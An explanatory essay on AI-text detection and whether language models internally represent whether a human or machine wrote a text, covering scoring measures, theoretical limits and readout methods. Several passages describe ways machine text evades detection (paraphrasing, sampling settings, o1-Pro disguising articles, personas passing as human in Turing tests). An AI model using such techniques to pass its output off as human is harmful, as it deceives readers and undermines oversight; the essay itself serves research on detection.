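# Generating human-like text and telling human from machine text: what detection accuracy shows about a language model's representation of authors

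## The question, and what is needed to state it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People regularly mistake the writing of such models, which include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, for a person's. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with another participant and a machine at the same time, then say which was human. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. The rate was 56% for LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same instructions and 21% for GPT-4o, one of the baselines.

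*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) defines an inverted Turing test as one in which AI models read the transcripts and judge whether the witness was a human or an AI. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below chance in this role, and adds a pilot study of his own. Four commercial models read short German chat messages, some written by students and some by AI, under five versions of the prompt. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, and the two that had written them identified at most 7% and 14% of their own.

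Many current models do much better on other texts. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models classify 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts generated by the same models. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52.0% accuracy, barely above guessing, and were strongly biased towards labelling texts as human. Models from 2026 averaged 93.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 99.2%. Differences in the texts probably explain part of the gap between these results and Laubrock's pilot. Yuan and colleagues typically asked for 150 to 300 words of continuous prose, while Laubrock's generators imitated a private group chat in a few short sentences.

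A text's author type is whether a human or a machine produced it. The question is whether a bad detection score shows that a model has no internal representation of author type, and whether a good score shows that it has one. Two arguments about bad scores are too hasty, for reasons that take some definitions to explain. One is that failure is odd, because the model itself produces machine text and learned to write from human text. The other is that failure is to be expected, because a good imitator leaves nothing to detect.

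### Predicting the next token

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability may sit on "Paris"; after "My favourite city is", it spreads over many names. To write, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole text:

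P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure mentions authors. But the author can matter to the guess. A passage with two typing errors in its first line will probably contain a third, and one reason is that people make typing errors more often than language models do. A network that somehow kept track of author type could therefore predict a little better. An internal quantity that tracks author type, and that the model uses when it predicts text, is a latent author variable. (Representation comes in grades, and a quantity that an outsider can merely decode from the network is a weaker thing than one on which the predictions depend.)

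The network processes text through several dozen layers to produce probabilities. In each layer it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers also known as activations, for every position in the text. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the prediction comes from the last position after the final layer. When someone shows a model a passage and then asks who wrote it, whatever the network has extracted from the passage can therefore reach the answer only through the positions after the passage. These are the words of the question, the cue for the answer and the last position itself. The network can fail to carry the information through these positions to the answer.

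### Base models, post-training and probes

A base model is a network that has had only this training. It continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then optimise it towards the answers that people or other AI systems prefer, and often add reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage, went through these steps in that order.

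The distinction matters partly because post-training changes the prose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how a model continues the same human-written opening before and after post-training, using pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. The post-trained model's continuations share less verbatim wording with a reference corpus of human text than the base model's do. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram gave much higher "human" scores to continuations by the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B than to those by the instruction-tuned versions. "Machine text" thus covers at least two different kinds of prose, and a model that recognises the assistant's style may still fail to detect text from a base model.

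A researcher can get a verdict from a model by asking it, or by applying a probe to its internal states. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The researcher collects the network's states for texts of known authorship, fits the probe's weights on some of the texts and tests it on the rest. The network itself does not change. If the probe sorts the test texts well, the states contain information about authorship in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

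The test texts must not share a source with the training texts. Each of Laubrock's AI texts was based on a human original, so he kept each original and everything derived from it on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a probe could score better by recognising topics from training.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that human and machine text occupy linearly separable regions of a model's internal space, but cautions that this does not establish a single universal direction for machine text. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies do not provide for closed models. Asking the model, probing its states and scoring the text's likelihood are all readouts, which are procedures that turn what a network computes into a verdict.

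### Why alignment researchers asked

The question has come up before in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor, a system that uses some model of the world to estimate which text comes next. They compare the collection of training data to a camera that records only text. The circumstances that produced the text, such as the date, are hidden, so a good predictor has to infer them from the words it has seen. A prompt then serves as evidence about those circumstances. In a reply to a reader's doubts, the hidden variables are described as a conceptual aid rather than a claim about the literal mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues also say they are unsure how well the predictor view fits models after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

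On this view, the author is another hidden variable. If the model takes the author to be another AI, possibly a malign one, it may produce text that nobody should trust. Hubinger and colleagues therefore include among their open problems how well models can predict whether an AI or a human wrote a piece of text, and whether this changes when the AI is the model itself. They do not say how to interpret the answers. If a model scored 52%, or 99%, what would that show about how it represents the author?

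### How to score a judge

The answer depends partly on what the percentage measures. Suppose a judge, human or program, reads eight texts, four by people and four by machines, and scores each with the probability, in percent, that a machine wrote it.

| Texts | Scores for "machine" |
|---|---|
| Four by people | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| Four by machines | 6, 11, 14, 20 |

The judge answers "machine" only when the score exceeds 50, so it answers "human" eight times. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 50%, no better than random guessing. A reader who saw only the answers would conclude that this judge cannot tell the texts apart.

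Comparing the scores gives a different result. Pairing every machine text with every human text makes 16 pairs, and the machine text has the higher score in 15 of them. The exception pairs the machine text that scored 6 with the human text that scored 9. The fraction 15/16, or about 0.94, is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

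The threshold of 50 is the judge's criterion, the score at which its answer switches from "human" to "machine". With a threshold of 10, the same judge would get seven texts right with the same eight scores. Someone else can correct a bad criterion without teaching the judge anything about texts.

Sensitivity, written d′, expresses the quality of the ranking in other units. It says how many standard deviations lie between the average score of the machine texts and the average score of the human texts, wherever the threshold happens to be. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

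d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.92 gives about 2. The judge in the example comes out at roughly 2.2. Anyone who computed sensitivity from the eight answers alone, ignoring the scores, would have got 0.

Swapping the two rows of the table gives the people's texts the higher scores. The judge still answers "human" eight times and accuracy is still 50%, but the AUC falls to 1/16 and d′ to about −2.2, and no threshold lifts accuracy above 50%. The threshold applies to all texts alike, so it cannot put them in the wrong order. The reversed scores carry as much information about authorship as the original ones, and someone who knew about the reversal could do well by flipping every verdict and choosing a suitable threshold.

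Language models readily supply such scores. In his main experiments, Laubrock ends the prompt with a cue for the answer and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the German words for "AI" and "human" as the next word. The score is log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"), and the answer switches at zero. In the pilot study, he asked the commercial models to rate their confidence. None of them called more than a few of the AI messages AI. Yet the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.8. Those of GPT-5.4-mini gave an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that its ranking was mostly backwards. Judged only by how often they answered "AI", both models would have seemed unable to tell the messages apart.

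The result that Yuan and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, should therefore be read with care. On sets with equal numbers of human and machine texts, it averaged 48.5% accuracy and an F1-score of 2.5%. F1 combines the share of machine texts that a judge catches with the share of its "machine" verdicts that are correct, and it is 0 for a judge who never says "machine" correctly. The model scored almost the same as a judge who answers "human" every time, who would get 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0. Yuan and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict and a prose explanation, so these figures don't show how the model would have ranked the texts.

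The wording of the question can even change the sign of d′. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of answers to questions about a short story, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. GPT-4 had a d′ of 0.79 when asked which answer came from the AI, but −1.11 when asked which came from the human. This seems to be because GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer for both questions, and the longer answer was usually the AI's. GPT-5, judging human answers against GPT-5's, had a d′ of about 2 on both questions.

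### Two inferences

With these terms in hand, the two tempting conclusions can stand as arguments. One runs from failure to absence:

1. If a model represented author type, it could report the author type of a text when asked.
2. The model cannot report it.
3. So the model does not represent author type.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, and both are in doubt. The first assumes that a model can use what it represents internally when it answers. Laubrock separates encoding the text's cues in the network's states from reading those states out in response to a question, so a wrong answer may come from the second step alone. Zhao and colleagues draw a related distinction at an earlier stage, between the information that the texts contain and a judge's success in extracting it. If human and machine texts in some collection are statistically alike, every judge will fail on them, including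 one that tracks author type well when the texts differ. The first premise therefore needs at least the qualification "when the text carries evidence". In the second premise, "cannot" is a strong word for what an experimenter observes, which is that a model did not report author type under a particular prompt and by a particular measure. Another measure may give a different result, since an accuracy of 50% is compatible with an AUC of 0.94.

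The other argument runs from success to presence:

1. The model detects machine text well.
2. Only a representation of author type explains this.
3. So the model represents author type.

Here the first premise is often true of recent models, at least for the texts in the test. It is less clear whether it holds when a probe does the detecting, because the probe has learned from labelled examples and the network itself may never have sorted texts that way.

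Most of the doubt concerns the word "only". Machine text differs from human text in length, punctuation and typing errors, among other things, and a system can detect such differences without representing who wrote the text. Zhao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a dozen features of this kind. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, but few people would say that it represents authors. A model might also recognize human texts from its training data. The human texts in Yuan and colleagues' experiment come from a public dataset, so a 2026 model may have been trained on some of them. Finally, a model might have an internal quantity that tracks author type, but use it when asked about authorship and not when predicting the next token. It would then pass the test in Hubinger and colleagues' list without having a latent author variable.

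## When human and machine text can be told apart at all

Suppose a judge knows exactly how often people write each possible text, and how often a particular machine does. Let p(x) be the probability that a person produces the text x, and q(x) the probability that the machine does. If half of the judge's texts come from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person wrote x:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

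This is the optimal discriminator. A judge who answers "human" when D*(x) is above one half and "machine" when it is below makes as few mistakes as anyone can. Imagine that people and a chatbot reply to "How are you?" in only three ways:

| Reply | p (people) | q (chatbot) | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine, thanks." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "ok u" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

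The judge has to guess at "Fine, thanks." and has better than even odds on the other two replies. Overall the judge is right 60% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + TV(p, q)/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. To compute it, take the gap between p and q for every text, add up the gaps and halve the sum. In the example this gives (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The distance is 0 when both sources write every text equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

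*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) relates a judge's accuracy to its advantage, which is the share of machine texts it calls "machine" minus the share of human texts it calls "machine". Accuracy is one half plus half the advantage, and no judge's advantage exceeds the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text.

If q equals p, then D*(x) is one half for every text, and every judge performs at chance, even a network with an excellent author variable. Failure to tell such texts apart is therefore not evidence that a network represents authors poorly.

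Nobody knows p and q for real writing, but any successful judge gives a lower bound on the distance between them. An accuracy of 80% on balanced classes means, sampling error aside, that the distance is at least 0.6. So if one judge fails where another succeeds on the same texts, the texts contained evidence that the first judge did not use. Zhao and colleagues' logistic regression succeeded, for instance, so a lack of evidence in the answers does not explain GPT-4's errors on them. But the failure of every known judge would not show that the evidence is missing, because a better judge may still turn up.

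### Why training works against detection

In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns by trying to fool a discriminator. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked why this method never caught on for text, and concluded that ordinary next-token training already achieves much the same thing.

Training lowers a quantity called log loss, the average of −log q(x) over the texts in the training data. Suppose that someone has a working detector f, which gives each text a suspicion score between 0 and 1. On average, the machine's texts score higher than the training texts by an amount a. Then one can build a new generator:

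q′(x) = q(x) · e^(−a·f(x)) / Z

The exponential makes suspicious texts less probable, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that q′ has a lower log loss than q by at least a²/2. In the chatbot example, if the detector scores the long third reply 1 and the other replies 0, the advantage a is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the log loss must fall by at least 0.02. It actually falls by about 0.035, because the new chatbot gives the long reply about 35% of the time instead of 40%, closer to the human 20%.

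One can repeat this step until no detector of the available kind works. Conversely, under mild conditions, if another model has a lower log loss on the training texts, comparing the probabilities the two models give to a text yields a detector for the worse model. For whole texts, Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The paper therefore proves a version that adjusts one token at a time, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary.

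The equivalence between generating human-like text and detecting machine text requires generators and detectors of similar power. Suppose a generator can only model people's ages as evenly spread between 0 and some maximum. To give the oldest living person any probability, the maximum must be 119, the record when the example was written. About one simulated person in six is then over 100, which any judge would notice, but the generator can't use what the judge noticed because it can only spread ages evenly.

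*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to stretches of k tokens. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Suppose two such networks, one slightly larger than the other, are each trained as well as their size allows. If the larger one's loss is hardly any lower, no judge below a certain size can reliably tell the smaller network's continuations from real ones. If such a judge existed, the larger network could have contained it and used it to lower its loss. The guarantee assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, and it allows a running time that grows exponentially with the square of k. It therefore shows that training moves a network toward text that is harder to tell from real text, but it shows much less about how close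 any real model has come.

We should generally expect a base model to be weak at telling its own samples from human text. If the network already computed something that separated the two, it could have used that to predict human text better, and training rewards better prediction. Failure at this task is therefore poor evidence that the network has no representation of authors.

A good imitator may still be able to recognise its own work. Cao and Vempala cover only judges much smaller than the generator, whereas a model that judges itself is the same size. Checking text can also be easier than writing it. They mention a prompt that asks for the prime factors of 49990139543. A model that cannot factor large numbers will give wrong factors, but a judge can catch the mistake by multiplying them.

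The argument does not apply to most of the text that people want to detect. Training penalises a model for the distance between its own distribution and its training data, but not for the distance between another model's text and human text. A Llama model may therefore be unable to detect its own samples but still detect GPT's easily. The training data may also contain machine text, in which case a perfect predictor imitates the mixture of human and machine text rather than human text alone.

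Sampling is another source of difference, because programs seldom draw tokens from the model's probabilities unchanged. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, generated their machine texts with four settings, three of which limited the choice to the 30, 50 or 100 most probable tokens. With a limit of 50, the program never picks a token ranked 51st or lower, though people sometimes write one. A lower temperature, another common setting, makes probable tokens more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 60 to 40 between two words become about 69 to 31. Text sampled in this way would differ from human text even if training had made q equal to p.

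Post-training rewards answers that need not resemble what people write. Unsurprisingly, commercial detectors rate text from base models as more human than text from assistants.

### How length changes the odds

Even a slight difference between two sources becomes detectable in a long enough text. Suppose short grammatical words such as "the" and "of" make up 50% of human text and 55% of machine text, each word is an independent draw, and the sources differ in nothing else. In a text of n words, the average counts of these words are 0.50n and 0.55n, and the standard deviation of the count is about √n/2. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so d′, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is about 0.1√n. With a threshold halfway between the averages, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal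 variable falls below x.

| Words | Average count, human | Average count, machine | Standard deviation | d′ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 100 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 94% |

For a single word the best accuracy is 52.5%, which few experiments could tell apart from guessing.

A judge can also weigh the evidence word by word using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Each word of the class multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each other word multiplies them by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. After 100 words with 55 from the class, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, so even a perfect judge should be only 62% confident. After 1,000 words in the same proportion, the odds are about 150 to 1.

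A predictor that tracked author type perfectly would therefore have to stay near even odds through the opening sentences. But real human and machine texts differ in many features at once, so a judge who combines those features needs fewer words to tell the texts apart. One model ranked the short chat messages in Laubrock's pilot well, which suggests this.

### Two papers on whether detection is possible

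Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other in 2023 drew opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, bounded the AUC of any detector. Whatever threshold a judge sets, the share of machine texts caught can exceed the share of human texts wrongly flagged by at most TV. The area under the best curve that this allows gives

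AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.1 caps the AUC at about 0.60, and 0.2 caps it at 0.68. A university that wants to catch 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly accusing at most 1% of honest students needs a distance of at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that more advanced models come closer to the human text they imitate. Sadasivan and colleagues say this is hard to test, but they offer two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language whose texts were three tokens long, which let them compute the exact distance between each network's output and the language. Larger networks came closer. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with a collection of web text. Real token sequences are too varied to count, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group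 labels. The distance again fell as model size increased. But sorting words into five groups discards most of the information a judge could use, and GPT-2 is a base model, not an assistant.

They also point out that a developer can deliberately make the distance between human and machine text large. A watermarking program, for example, favours words from a list that changes with the preceding word. A program that has the list can easily detect the resulting text, which may look ordinary to every reader without it. A judge without the list can therefore fail to distinguish texts that are statistically far apart.

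Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound and object to its use. It applies to a single text, and a judge often has more than one. Someone who wonders whether a Twitter account is a bot can read all its posts. If the posts are independent, the distance between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two sources are exactly alike. For sources at distance δ, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed at the order of

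(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

The amount of text needed to tell human from machine writing scales with 1/δ², so halving the distance δ quadruples it. Some differences can be detected with less text. If a machine uses a certain phrase in 1% of its texts and people never use it, 1/δ² is 10,000, but a few hundred texts will usually suffice. Dependence between samples increases the amount needed, because sentences on one topic partly repeat the same evidence. A second theorem adds terms for this.

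Their experimental results changed in the direction the theory predicts. As the passages got longer, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing the machine texts lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length. A simple classifier improved from an AUC of 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores are normally distributed, twice as much independent evidence should raise an AUC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else probably helped, perhaps passages that recur in several pairs.

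The two results are compatible. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues describe applies to a teacher with one essay, but a platform with a thousand posts from one account can often overcome it. Whether the limit matters for the teacher depends on how much human and machine essays actually differ, which neither proof establishes.

### How detectable text is in 2026

The distance between human text and the ordinary prose of AI assistants is very large. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English human texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

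Since the difference between these two rates cannot exceed the total variation distance, the distance in this collection must be around 0.97 or more. That is more than Sadasivan and colleagues' plagiarism example requires. Their inequality still holds, but machine text has not converged with human text as expected, at least for assistants. This is probably because developers train assistants to do much more than imitate. The documents are also fairly long, averaging 751 words.

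The public texts might have been in the detectors' training data, so Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, added 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The frontier models also agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of 1,000 news articles from after the models' release. This is weaker evidence, since two detectors can agree and both be wrong.

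The same work shows that accuracy can be low because the judge is weak. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled the prose with 55% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 reached 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. All three read the same documents, so GPT-4o's score is a poor measure of how much evidence the texts contained.

Dedicated detectors can score even higher on text from the sources they were trained on. Gromadzki and colleagues built their best detector by training a classification layer on top of an otherwise unchanged language model, and it labelled up to 99.6% of tokens correctly. But its training and test texts came from the same corpus and the same 21 generators, most of them small open models, so text from an unfamiliar generator could be harder to classify.

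Most people are bad at telling human from machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. Training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%, and with poems readers scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. These numbers alone do not show whether the texts lacked detectable differences or the readers missed them.

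The answer is clearer for articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five expert readers judged 300 articles. Their majority vote was nearly perfect, and Pangram's was the only automatic detector tested that matched it. In the hardest condition, OpenAI's o1-Pro wrote the articles and disguised them as human. The experts' vote caught all of them, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which rely on a language model's likelihoods, caught 6.7% and 23.3%. The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "significantly". This is similar to the word-class example, except that the experts had learned which words to look for.

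### Text that people and machines write together

All these figures depend on labeling every text as either human or machine. When a person edits a machine's draft, or a machine polishes a person's, somebody has to decide which label is correct. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) collect conflicting definitions of machine-generated text from earlier work. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a person's essay after a grammar check. Another covers only cohesive, grammatical and relevant content, so a machine's bad writing would not count.

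Geng and Poibeau argue that, in practice, detectors target only the text that models produce in response to common, direct prompts. They cite work in which small changes to sampling settings severely reduced detectors' accuracy, and suggest that fine-tuned models may also be harder to detect. Human writing may also change, because people who read a lot of machine text may start to write like it. Both p and q therefore depend on when the text was written and on how people use the models.

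Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. The two can have different sources, as when a person retells a model's story in their own words or a model rewrites a person's argument. In the smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the prose in 96.5% of fully machine-written documents, but in only 81.2% of those where a model had written or revised a person's ideas.

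Part of that drop comes from how the benchmarks label edited text. They count a human text as machine prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. In one benchmark, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, which is about 15 words in a 751-word document. The edited and unedited versions are then nearly identical but have opposite labels, so no judge can be expected to separate them well.

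*Your AI Text is not Mine* (2026) recommends deciding what a detector is for before choosing a definition of AI text and a measure. A journal that forbids all AI assistance needs to detect any AI involvement, and the main danger is then false accusations. Someone who only wants to find mostly machine-written pages can tolerate a few AI-edited sentences. False positives were still common under some definitions, even with the detector Pangram. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so it may label an essay lightly polished by AI as human, which is correct under its own definition but wrong under the benchmark's. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on such documents.

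## Four ways to get a verdict on authorship from one network

Someone who speaks both Dutch and German can tell which language a letter is in by considering how natural it would sound in each. Someone who speaks neither can count the letter pair "ij", which is common in Dutch and rare in German. Statisticians call the first method generative and the second discriminative. Applied to authorship, a generative classifier models p(x | author), how probable the text x is from each kind of author, and gets to a verdict with Bayes' rule:

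log [p(machine | x) / p(human | x)] = log [p(x | machine) / p(x | human)] + log [p(machine) / p(human)]

The last term is the prior, which depends on how common each kind of author is. A discriminative classifier models p(author | x) directly, without having to model how either kind of author writes.

For a long time, most researchers preferred the discriminative method because it looks like less work. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited training data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to approach its own best performance. Under some conditions, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas for logistic regression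 it grows in proportion to the number of features. Their experiments on 15 datasets showed both patterns, so the better choice depends on how much labelled data there is.

A language model learns generatively, mostly from text without author labels, so it gives p(x), the probability of a text from any source. Researchers have at least four ways to get from p(x) to a verdict about the author.

### The four readouts

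The likelihood score makes no mention of authors. Run the text through the model, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

ℓ(x) = (1/n) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

A text that scores above some threshold counts as machine-written, because programs mostly pick probable tokens and people pick improbable ones more often.

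The preface comparison is generative classification with one network in both roles. Score the whole text after a sentence such as "The following was written by an AI", score it again after "The following was written by a human", and subtract:

log P(x | AI preface) − log P(x | human preface)

If both kinds of author are equally common, a positive difference favours machine authorship. Otherwise, we have to add the prior, as in Bayes' rule. One weakness is that the preface may be false. Much of the older text presented as the work of an AI is science fiction, so the model may partly be estimating how a robot in a story would talk.

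The direct question comes after the text. Its score is the one that Laubrock used for German chat messages, the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

log P("AI" | x, question) − log P("human" | x, question)

A probe scores the network's internal state h(x), with fitted weights w and a constant b:

w · h(x) + b

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* feeds each text to Llama-3-8B and records every layer's state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers. It then compresses each list to the 100 directions along which the training texts vary most, and fits a logistic regression for each layer. A new text's score is its position along the regression's direction, averaged over the layers. Of the four readouts, only this one needs labelled examples of human and machine text for anything beyond choosing a threshold.

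### One message, conflicting verdicts

Our example is the message "Happy birthday, hope you have a great day". We treat each word as one token and use invented log probabilities.

| Word | No preface | After the human preface | After the AI preface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −6.0 | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| birthday | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| hope | −2.7 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| you | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| have | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
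| a | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| great | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| day | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | −12.3 | −11.6 | −15.2 |

The likelihood score is −12.3/8, or about −1.5 per word. If the threshold is −2.5, the message is much too predictable to be classified as human, so the verdict is "machine".

The preface comparison gives −15.2 − (−11.6) = −3.6. The message is about 37 times as probable after the human preface, perhaps because people send birthday wishes more often than programs do. With equal priors, the probability that a person wrote it is 97%.

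If the prompt asks who wrote the message, the model might give "AI" a log probability of −0.6 and "human" −1.4. The difference of 0.8 means the model rates "AI" about 2.2 times as likely as "human". The same network has then produced two verdicts of "machine" and one of "human" for the same eight words.

The likelihood score and the preface comparison are consistent. If half of all messages come from each source, the probability of the message without a preface should be the average of its probabilities with each preface, and (e^−11.6 + e^−15.2)/2 is indeed about e^−12.3. If the preface comparison is right, the likelihood verdict is wrong only because people also write stock phrases, which a threshold on predictability cannot account for.

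The direct question is a different matter. In a single joint distribution over authors and texts, the probability of an author together with a text can be written in two ways:

P(author) × P(x | author) = P(x) × P(author | x)

So the answer to the question has to equal the preface comparison plus the prior. To get from −3.6 to 0.8, the prior would have to be 4.4, or about 81 machine-written messages for every human one. A model could in principle have this prior. Its scores would then be coherent but its prior inaccurate, and the error would be mild, because a prior shifts the scores of all texts equally and so only moves the criterion. A researcher can test this by comparing the two scores on many texts. If the gap between them varies, no prior can reconcile them.

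### Why training does not make the readouts agree

The rule above holds for a distribution over authors and texts, but a language model defines a distribution over strings. A preface followed by a message is a different string from the same message followed by a question and an answer, so a model can give the two unrelated probabilities without breaking any law of probability.

Only the training data could tie the two together. The average loss is a sum over contexts c, the stretches of text after which the model has to predict a token:

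loss = Σ f(c) × (loss at c)

where f(c) is how often the context occurs in the data. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Passages followed by a question about whether a person or a machine wrote them, and then by the right answer, must be rare on the web, and they were surely rarer before 2022. Suppose they make up one context in a billion, and that the model's loss there is 3 units higher than it could be. Fixing this would lower the average loss by three billionths of a unit, so training exerts almost no pressure to fix it.

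The model's behaviour in such contexts depends on how it generalises from others, such as quizzes and exam questions, and it may generalise well. Post-training adds many more questions with answers, though perhaps few about authorship. But prefaces that name a human or an AI as the author are also uncommon, so when the two readouts disagree, there is no general reason to trust the preface comparison over the answer.

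### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how well such readouts match on simpler matters. To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

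They compared direct measurement with three wordings of the question on six models. Three were Flan-T5 models with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The models had to do four things:

- predict the last word of a sentence, for 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items that appeared after the models' training;
- choose the more plausible ending, such as "The archer released the arrow" over "The archer released the interview";
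- judge whether a single sentence was good English;
- choose the better of two sentences that differed in one point of grammar.

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, but the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best when it received an instruction, and the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well at choosing plausible endings with the most roundabout question. The scores from the two methods correlated less as the task and the wording moved further from predicting the next word. Every model that was above chance judged grammar more accurately when it saw both sentences together than when it saw one at a time.

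Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to what linguists call competence, and that its answers to prompts correspond to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir, whose view they discuss, rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a tired or hurried person can recover from a mistake with more time, but a language model does not benefit from extra time, so its errors are errors of competence. The dispute is partly about the word "competence". Even if Katzir is right, a network that ranks sentences correctly by probability but answers a question about them wrongly contains information that its answer does not reflect.

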